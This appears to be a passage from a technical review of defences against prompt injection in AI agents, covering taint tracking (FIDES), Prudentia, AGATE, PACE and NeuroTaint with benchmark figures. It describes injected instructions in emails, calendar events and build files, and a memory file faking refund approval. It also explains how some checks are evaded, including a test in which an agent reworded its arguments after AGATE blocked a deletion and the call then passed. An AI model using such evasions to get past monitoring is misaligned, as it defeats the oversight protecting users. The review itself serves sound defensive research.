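Before turning the algorithm on, a company could run it on records of past sessions without blocking anything, count how many finished tasks it would have stopped, and correct the policies responsible. The company would learn much more about how much work the algorithm would disrupt from this test than from a list of possible pairs.

### Splitting a workflow

When a chain is too long to pass the check, the researchers advise splitting it into smaller ones and checking each separately. This makes sense when the tasks are independent. For example, an agent could search the web for a software library in one session and work on the company's accounts in another.

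Splitting the chain into two sessions is harder when one session needs the other's results. Suppose the first session queries the database and writes a summary, and the harness passes the summary to a second session that holds only the Slack notifier. If the harness sets C_0 to Confidential for the second session, step 3 rejects it just as it would have rejected the original chain, so the split achieves nothing. If the harness has no record of the summary's classification, the algorithm starts from Public and lets the second session post it, so the split removes the protection. Splitting helps only if something between the sessions makes the summary safe to release, such as a person who checks it.

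Instructions can also carry over from one session to the next. Dongol compares two agents that process emails in a loop and get their tools back for each new round. One keeps its old context, so an instruction from an earlier email can make it use the restored tools, while the other starts each round with an empty context and is safe. A fresh session protects the agent only if the harness doesn't pass the old text into it as notes or a summary.

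One solution is to pass very little of the retrieved text's content to the main agent. *L3M* (2026) describes an agent that sorts bug reports without reading them. A separate program gives each report to a temporary agent with no files, network access or other privileges, and asks whether the report describes a particular kind of fault. The program converts the reply to one of three fixed words and passes only that word to the main agent. A malicious report can take over the temporary agent and cause a wrong answer, but it can't send the main agent an instruction.

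Three words aren't enough for most programming work. *Twin Agent* (Hu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) describes a design that lets a little more text through. One agent reads untrusted material but can't take privileged actions. It follows the progress of a second agent, which has the tools, and sends it short hints about what to do next. The harness limits the length of the hints and checks them for injected instructions. Unlike the Microsoft researchers, Hu and colleagues measured usefulness on real tasks, including fixing bugs in public software projects. They report that their agents completed more of these tasks than earlier designs that separated reading from acting, while still preventing the injection attacks.

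This design relies on the observation that very short injections rarely work on current models, which could change as attackers adapt. In the bug-fixing test, the design protected the second agent from a malicious bug report. But that agent also reads the project's files directly, so the design would not have helped in Friendly Fire, where the misleading advice was in the project's README.

Dividing work among a team of agents has the same weakness. Alhindi (2026), in *Taming AI Agents with seL4*, points out that every agent in a team can satisfy the Rule of Two while the team as a whole breaks it. In an example accounts department, one agent reads suppliers' emails but can't pay anyone, and another manages the bank's list of payees but never opens an email. An instruction in an email can still pass from the first agent to one that checks invoices, and then to the one that manages the payees.

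Alhindi runs each agent and tool in its own compartment on seL4, a small operating system kernel with mathematically proven protections. A single specification lists which tools each agent can call and which agents can pass work to each other, so a reviewer can check the whole team before it starts. In tests with GPT-4o mini, an old and fairly weak model, limiting each agent's access in this way reduced successful injection attacks from 48% to 7%, with no significant drop in completed tasks. The approach suits a team with a fixed job, because nobody can add a tool or a connection without rebuilding the system.

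## Tracking where data came from before each tool call

The Most Restrictive Set algorithm rejected the mileage task because it used the file reader's rating rather than checking which file it opened. A finer control labels each piece of data for integrity and confidentiality. Taint tracking carries these labels from inputs to everything the agent derives from them, so the harness can check each call against the labels on the data that influenced it. FIDES, a system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft in 2025, illustrates how this works and its drawbacks.

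### How labels combine

The simplest integrity label has two values, trusted (T) and untrusted (U). A confidentiality label can be a list of the people who may read the data. When an agent combines two pieces of data, the result gets the join of their labels, written ⊔, which is the least restrictive label that respects both:

- T ⊔ U = U
- {Ana, Ben, Chloe} ⊔ {Ben, Chloe, Dev} = {Ben, Chloe}

A summary of a trusted report and a stranger's email is therefore untrusted, and only people allowed to read both documents may read it. A lattice, for this purpose, is a set of labels ordered by restrictiveness in which every pair has a join. FIDES uses both the integrity lattice and the readers lattice, so every item has both kinds of label.

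Nobody can tell exactly which parts of its context a language model used to write a reply, so FIDES gives the reply the join of the labels on everything in the context. If an agent reads fifty emails from colleagues and one from a stranger, every call it requests afterwards is untrusted, even if the call has nothing to do with the stranger's email. Costa and colleagues mention less strict methods that estimate which messages influenced a reply and regenerate it from those alone, but FIDES doesn't use them.

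### Two rules for tool calls

Before each call, the harness can apply two rules to these labels.

Under the **trusted action** rule, an agent may make a consequential call, such as a payment, only if the choice of tool and all the arguments are trusted. In symbols, ℓ_tool ⊔ ℓ₁ ⊔ … ⊔ ℓₙ = T, where ℓ₁ to ℓₙ are the integrity labels of the arguments.

An agent may send data only to people who are permitted to read it, so the set of recipients, R, must be a subset of the set of permitted readers, S.

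The permitted-flow rule limits the damage an injected instruction can do, but doesn't stop it from causing a call. A stranger's email might still make the agent send a message, but the rule blocks any message that would reveal a private file to someone outside that file's list of readers.

For tools that send data, such as email, Costa and colleagues mostly accepted a call that met either rule. A user can then deliberately send a private document to an outsider, as long as nothing untrusted has entered the context. The agent can also compare the company's travel policy with the tax authority's rate. If it opens the policy first, the context is still trusted when it requests the web page, so the request is allowed. If the page contains an instruction to post the policy on a public site, the context is now untrusted and the public isn't allowed to read the policy, so the call meets neither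 rule and the harness blocks it.

The either-or version doesn't protect against honest mistakes. The calendar agent that told colleagues about a medical appointment was working with its user's own entries, so its context was trusted and the rule would have allowed the email. Preventing that leak requires applying the permitted-flow rule in every case.

### Keeping untrusted text out of the context

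If the harness applied only these rules, an agent could do very little after opening its mail. FIDES avoids some of this restriction by hiding untrusted results in variables. The model sees a variable's name and can pass it to another tool, but doesn't see the contents. Suppose a user wants the agent to summarize the last three emails and send the summary to a colleague on Slack.

1. The agent calls the mail reader. The harness stores the untrusted text in a variable and shows the model only its name.
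2. The agent asks a separate model, which has no tools, to summarise the variable. The harness stores the summary in a new variable.
3. The agent calls the Slack tool with the colleague's name and the second variable. The harness fills in the summary as it makes the call.

The model choosing the calls never reads the emails, so instructions in them can't change its plan. They can still spoil the summary, for example by telling the separate model to return nothing. Willison proposed this division between two models in 2023. FIDES builds on this by hiding only what would make the context's label more restrictive, so the agent can still read any trusted fields.

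Sometimes the agent can't choose its next step without knowing what the text contains. If the user wants a calendar entry created only when an email asks for a meeting, the agent can ask the separate model a yes-or-no question and look at the answer. The harness restricts the answer to yes or no, so a stranger can't put instructions in it, though they can still make it wrong, as with the one-word verdicts on bug reports.

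FIDES can include an answer's type in its label. The types are ordered by how much information they can hold: yes or no, then a choice from a fixed list, then free text. A policy could allow a call based on an untrusted yes or no but block one based on untrusted free text. In the meeting example, though, the date and guest list also come from the email, so a stranger still decides much of what goes into the calendar. Costa and colleagues left these restricted answers out of their main tests because few of the tasks needed them.

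### The calendar attack under these rules

In LayerX's calendar attack, the user's request is trusted, but the event comes from a stranger, so reading it makes the context untrusted. When the model then tries to call the command runner, the harness blocks the call under the trusted-action rule, even if neither the model nor the harness recognises the event as an attack. The harness would also block a harmless command from a colleague's event, unless it labelled events by author and treated colleagues as trusted.

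Hiding the event in a variable keeps the context trusted, but then the agent can't read the event it is supposed to handle. If it reveals the text, it loses access to the command runner, as before. If it instead asks the separate model to choose between replying, rescheduling and doing nothing, the stranger can influence only that choice.

The agent could also ask the separate model to extract the commands from the event, then pass its answer to the command runner without reading it. The choice of tool would be trusted, but a stranger would have written the code. The full trusted-action rule blocks this call because it also checks the arguments. The version that Costa and colleagues tested checked only the choice of tool, so it would have let the command run. None of the tools in that test ran code, but one sent money, and a stranger's bill could have supplied the account number in the same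 way.

An execution tool therefore needs a strict rule for the code it runs, even if other tools can accept untrusted text. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) uses policies that set a separate requirement for each tool argument. Such a policy could require a trusted command for the shell but allow an untrusted message body for Slack.

### Labelling what a shell reads and writes

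Files and databases need labels too, because they can carry untrusted text to a later call. FIDES labels a tool's result with the join of the labels on the call, its arguments, and everything the tool may read. It gives the same label to everything the tool may write to.

Taint tracking is easy to apply to a calendar reader, which reads one calendar and writes nothing. A shell without a sandbox can read every file the user can open and contact any server. To be safe, the harness would have to label every result untrusted and share it only with those allowed to read the user's most private file. It would also have to relabel every file the command might have changed, so after one command almost nothing on the machine would be trusted. Taint tracking therefore seems to need a sandbox to be of much use with a shell, because only an enforced limit establishes what the shell could have read or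 written.

*Flowsh* (2026) describes a shell that narrows this further by monitoring what each command actually uses. After a command finishes, Flowsh joins the labels of the files and network addresses the command accessed and applies the result to its output and to every file it created or changed. Flowsh stores the labels with the files, so they last into later sessions. It ignores the order of reads and writes within a command, so a private file read at the end also restricts files the command wrote earlier. The monitoring still has to cover everything that acts for the command. If a command can get Docker to read a file for it, as in the sandbox escapes, the shell may not record the access.

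Labelling a command's results also comes too late to stop the command. Suppose the user asks the agent to run a project's tests and, as in Adversa AI's demonstration, a stranger has altered the build file. The trusted-action rule checks only the choice of tool and the argument, `make test`. Both are trusted, so the rule allows the call. The harness would also have to check the labels of the files that the command is about to execute, or run the command where it can do no harm.

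### What FIDES stopped and what it cost

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks and 36 attacker goals in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack applications. With GPT-4o, a model now well behind the frontier, 152 injections succeeded against an ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES with its policy checks turned off. With the checks on, AgentDojo's scoring recorded three successes, all on Slack, but the researchers counted none because they judged all three to be false positives, such as a call that the harness had blocked.

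The researchers labelled a field untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, so every attack was labelled correctly. The zero shows that the rules work when the labels are correct, but a company might label its data incorrectly. For example, a harness that trusted everything from Sentry's server would have let agentjacking through.

The table gives the percentage of ordinary tasks completed when there was no attack. "Labels only" means an ordinary agent with policy checks but no variables. The averages weight each application equally.

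| Application | GPT-4o, no checks | GPT-4o, labels only | GPT-4o, FIDES | o1, no checks | o1, labels only | o1, FIDES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 | 70.0 | 48.0 | 64.5 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 | 82.0 | 75.0 | 68.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 | 96.2 | 37.5 | 56.2 |
| Slack | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 | 87.6 | 17.1 | 54.3 |
| Average | 84.3 | 41.9 | 50.0 | 84.0 | 44.4 | 60.8 |

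Variables recovered part of the performance lost to the checks, about 8 percentage points with GPT-4o and 16 with o1, a reasoning model that handled variables better. With o1, the average still fell from 84% to 61%, a loss Costa and colleagues call modest. Many banking tasks failed because they required the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policy forbids. In the travel tasks, many tools could run in an untrusted context anyway, so variables mostly gave the model more chances to make mistakes.

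### Leaks through the order of calls

Costa and colleagues prove that this kind of tracking can enforce a property called explicit secrecy. Take any fixed sequence of calls, and let g be its combined effect on stored data. If two starting states d₁ and d₂ differ only in private data, g must leave everything public the same in both:

d₁ =_L d₂ ⇒ g(d₁) =_L g(d₂)

Here =_L means that the public parts match. Explicit secrecy rules out copying a private value into a public place, but it doesn't account for why the agent chose that sequence of calls. Suppose an agent reads a confidential sales forecast, then posts one public document if sales are rising and a different one if they are falling. Each post contains only public text, but anyone who knows the pattern learns the forecast. Repeated choices can reveal more, as Paul's letter links did. Explicit secrecy also doesn't cover information that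 can leak through timing or the size of network messages.

A stronger property, non-interference, would prevent leaks through the choice of calls. Costa and colleagues rejected it because it would essentially forbid any publicly visible action after the agent had read something private. Allowing these leaks seems the right compromise for most office work, since a few leaked choices are much less harmful than a leaked document. It is riskier for short secrets such as passwords, especially if an attacker can make the agent repeat the choice many times.

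### Asking for fewer approvals

When a call breaks a rule, a harness can ask the user whether to allow it instead of refusing it, so the number of questions is a useful measure of how much a policy burdens the user. In February 2026, Kolluri and colleagues published Prudentia, a version of FIDES in which the agent takes the rules into account when planning. Each tool's description includes its policy, and the agent must explain why it needs to reveal a variable before doing so.

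Prudentia also lets the agent ask the user to endorse data, which relabels it as trusted. Suppose an email contains a to-do list of ten items, each requiring a consequential call. If the agent reveals the email as untrusted text, the user has to approve all ten calls. If the user endorses the email instead, the agent can make them after one question.

The researchers compared four agents on AgentDojo. The ordinary agent asked before every consequential call, while FIDES, Prudentia and a labels-only agent asked only when a call broke a rule. The labels-only agent is not in the table. The number of questions is the total across successfully completed tasks, averaged over five runs.

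| Model | Questions: ordinary | Questions: FIDES | Questions: Prudentia | Completed without asking: ordinary | Completed without asking: FIDES | Completed without asking: Prudentia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.4 | 7.8 | 23.8 | 28.0% | 50.3% | 42.5% |
| o3-mini | 48.2 | 18.8 | 16.4 | 24.3% | 50.1% | 59.1% |
| o4-mini | 48.6 | 36.8 | 19.2 | 32.8% | 53.2% | 59.4% |
| GPT-5 | 52.0 | 41.3 | 7.3 | 35.1% | 57.1% | 72.7% |

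With GPT-5, Prudentia completed 72.7% of tasks without asking for approval, about as many as the ordinary agent completed with unlimited approvals (72.3%). Prudentia did worse than FIDES with GPT-4o, so the benefit depends on a model that can plan around the rules. Prudentia also costs more to run, at about 3.9 cents for an average banking task with GPT-4o compared with 1.5 cents for FIDES, though it had not been optimized for cost.

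Prudentia blocked every attack and asked no questions on WASP, a benchmark of attacks on web-browsing agents. The ordinary agent followed injected instructions in 15% to 61% of cases, depending on the model and website. But the legitimate tasks were only to post a comment or upvote a post, so the agent never had to read the untrusted text.

Endorsement also makes each answer more important, because endorsing an email with a hidden instruction makes the whole text trusted, while wrongly approving one call allows only one harmful action. The tests assumed that people would catch the harmful requests, but most of Anthropic's paid testers let a clearly dangerous command through, and people would probably do no better at spotting one bad sentence in a long email. Fewer questions may help people pay attention, but the prompt should at least show who wrote the text and which tools an endorsement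 would allow. Kolluri and colleagues leave the design of such prompts to future work.

### AGATE: exact approvals and copied text

AGATE, which Zhang and colleagues published in September 2026, limits what each approval covers. When a user approves a call, AGATE computes a fingerprint of the tool's name and all its arguments. The approval covers only calls with that fingerprint, in that session, for 30 minutes and three uses by default. If the recipient of a message changes, the user has to approve it again. AGATE accepts only the harness's own approval event, so writing in a file that the user has already agreed has no effect.

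In one test, a memory file stated that the user had approved refunds indefinitely, and the agent had two refunds to process. With no tools approved in advance, AGATE refused the refund call. But if the operator had given the refund tool general permission, the call would have passed this check, and AGATE would have had to rely on its check of the data.

In that second check, AGATE tracks specific text instead of marking the whole context untrusted. It registers the text that enters through files, web pages and tool results, and stores fingerprints of overlapping 12-character pieces. When a later call would take data across a protected boundary, it looks for those pieces in the arguments that carry the data. An agent can therefore read a stranger's page and keep working, as long as it doesn't copy registered text to a forbidden place.

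This also makes AGATE easy to evade by rewording. In a mailbox clean-up test, it blocked a deletion because the arguments contained registered text. The agent then rewrote the arguments and called the tool again, and AGATE allowed the call. FIDES would have kept the label, because it labels everything derived from the text, whatever the wording. AGATE's design includes decoding some disguised text before comparing it, but the tested version didn't do this, and decoding wouldn't catch a paraphrase.

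AGATE also blocked legitimate work. It issued eight refusals across six of 11 harmless file-processing scenarios. Five occurred because the task legitimately reused text from a file, two because a file's name happened to match, and only one correctly applied the data rules. Zhang and colleagues didn't measure how many of the six tasks failed, but a file-processing agent needs to reuse text from files, so an operator would have to list the permitted flows in advance.

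The paper's 153 attack records describe what agents did when they met each attack, including refusals, and many come from runs without AGATE, so 153 is not the number of attacks AGATE stopped. For the credential published in a DNS record, the researchers showed that an agent without AGATE would copy a stand-in value into the update and explained how AGATE could match it, but they didn't run that case with AGATE in place. Not every harness could enforce AGATE's decisions. In the tests, DeepSeek Harness could block a call, while the connection to OpenCode only recorded what AGATE found.

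### PACE: what the user authorised

*PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) gives a reason to check each call just before it runs instead of relying on reviews of tools. Suppose two mail skills contain identical code that sends whatever text the model supplies. One skill's instructions tell the model to use a fixed template, and the other's tell it to include a password. If a review can't tell the two apart, it can't safely exempt either from later checks, but the harness can see the actual message just before the call.

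PACE makes two checks at that point:

- The path check builds a graph of how data has moved through the session. If untrusted or protected data leads to an unsafe effect, it looks for a place to cut the path, usually by blocking the call.
- The effect check compares what the call would do with permissions derived from the user's request, including the operation, its target and any budget. Text that the agent retrieves can't add to these permissions.

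PACE's published guarantee requires the final call to pass both the path check and the effect check. In the experiments, PACE could also run a call that the path check blocked if the effect check approved it. This made the agent more useful, but the guarantee about data paths doesn't apply to such a call.

The evaluation of PACE covered eight benchmarks and three models (GPT-5.6-Luna, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen-3.8-27B). PACE had the lowest attack success rate in 62 of 79 comparisons and tied for lowest in another 14. On the full benchmarks, it reduced task completion by at most 2.9 percentage points. In the worst group of AgentDojo attacks, the success rate against the GPT model fell from 100% to 8.1%. PACE was much less effective on an enhanced version of InjecAgent, where 30.8% of attacks on that model still succeeded, compared with 50.5% without a defence.

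A separate test on 1,167 cases, all with the Qwen model, shows which check was responsible for the results. AgentDyn is a benchmark of more changeable tasks.

| Checks | AgentDojo attacks that succeeded | AgentDojo tasks completed | AgentDyn attacks that succeeded | AgentDyn tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.4% | 76.8% | 25.0% | 66.7% |
| Path only | 0% | 13.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Effect only | 0% | 64.6% | 1.7% | 36.7% |
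| Full PACE | 0% | 67.2% | 0% | 33.3% |

The path check stopped nearly all attacks and nearly all ordinary work. On AgentDyn it proposed a cut for 5,842 of 6,647 calls, or 88%, because an agent that constantly reads outside text makes very few calls that don't trace back to it. The effect check was almost as secure and let the agent do much more. Where data came from may therefore matter less than whether the user asked for the effect, at least when the request is clear. Even so, full PACE halved the number of AgentDyn tasks completed in this subset, a far larger drop than on the full benchmark.

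The calendar attack would test the effect check harder than a clear request would. "Take care of it" doesn't mention running code, so sensible permissions would exclude the command runner. But someone has to write the rules that turn such phrases into permissions. The researchers prepared theirs for each benchmark beforehand, and a company would have to do the same for its own tools.

The researchers also ran an automated attacker that searched for effective wording in 30 AgentDojo cases. It succeeded in 21 cases without a defence and in none with PACE. That is encouraging, but with only 30 cases, the attacker's true success rate against PACE could still be as high as 11%.

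Comparisons between these systems need care because the reported results for FIDES conflict. In the PACE experiments, FIDES let through 24% to 40% of WASP attacks, depending on the model, which was worse than having no defence. Kolluri and colleagues, who also worked on FIDES, say that it performs much like Prudentia on the same benchmark, where Prudentia stopped every attack. Most likely, the two groups connected FIDES to the browser differently or labelled the pages differently. A defence that depends on labels can evidently perform very badly when someone adapts it to a new setting.

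### NeuroTaint: auditing a run afterwards

The systems above have to decide before a call happens. NeuroTaint, which Cai, Wen and Tang (2026), in *Ghost in the Agent*, presented in April, examines the record of a finished run. It can't stop an attack, but it can afford slower methods, and it looks for three ways in which outside text may have influenced a later call:

- The text, or a reworded version, appears in the call's arguments. NeuroTaint looks for a unique marker that it added to the source, then for matching wording and similar meaning.
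- The text changed which call the agent made but doesn't appear in it. NeuroTaint gives another model the agent's history with the suspect text replaced by something neutral, and asks whether the agent would still have made the call.
- The agent saved the text in one session and used it in another. NeuroTaint keeps the label with the saved data, so it can connect the two.

Cai and colleagues built a benchmark of 400 scenarios based on 20 agent frameworks. Outside text influenced a sensitive tool call in half of the scenarios. NeuroTaint found 93.5% of these cases, and 92.1% of its alerts were correct, for an F1 score of 0.928. A detector modelled on FIDES scored 0.522.

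That comparison is a little unfair to FIDES. The detector raised an alert whenever it found a path from an untrusted source to a sensitive call, and many of those alerts counted as errors because the text hadn't influenced the call. FIDES blocks such calls on purpose, because it can't know in advance whether the text will have an effect. The detector's misses are more worrying, especially those where text passed through memory into another session without its label.

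Most of NeuroTaint's 13 misses came from text that the agent had reworded several times. Its test for hidden influence relies on a model's estimate of what an agent would have done, rather than rerunning the agent. When Claude Opus 4.6 was the agent, NeuroTaint found only 54.7% of the intended cases, partly because the stronger model refused some attacks before they reached a sensitive call.

An audit takes about a quarter of a second per run, so a company could routinely check all its agents' records. It could then restore labels that were lost between sessions, or tighten the policy for a tool that keeps receiving text from strangers.
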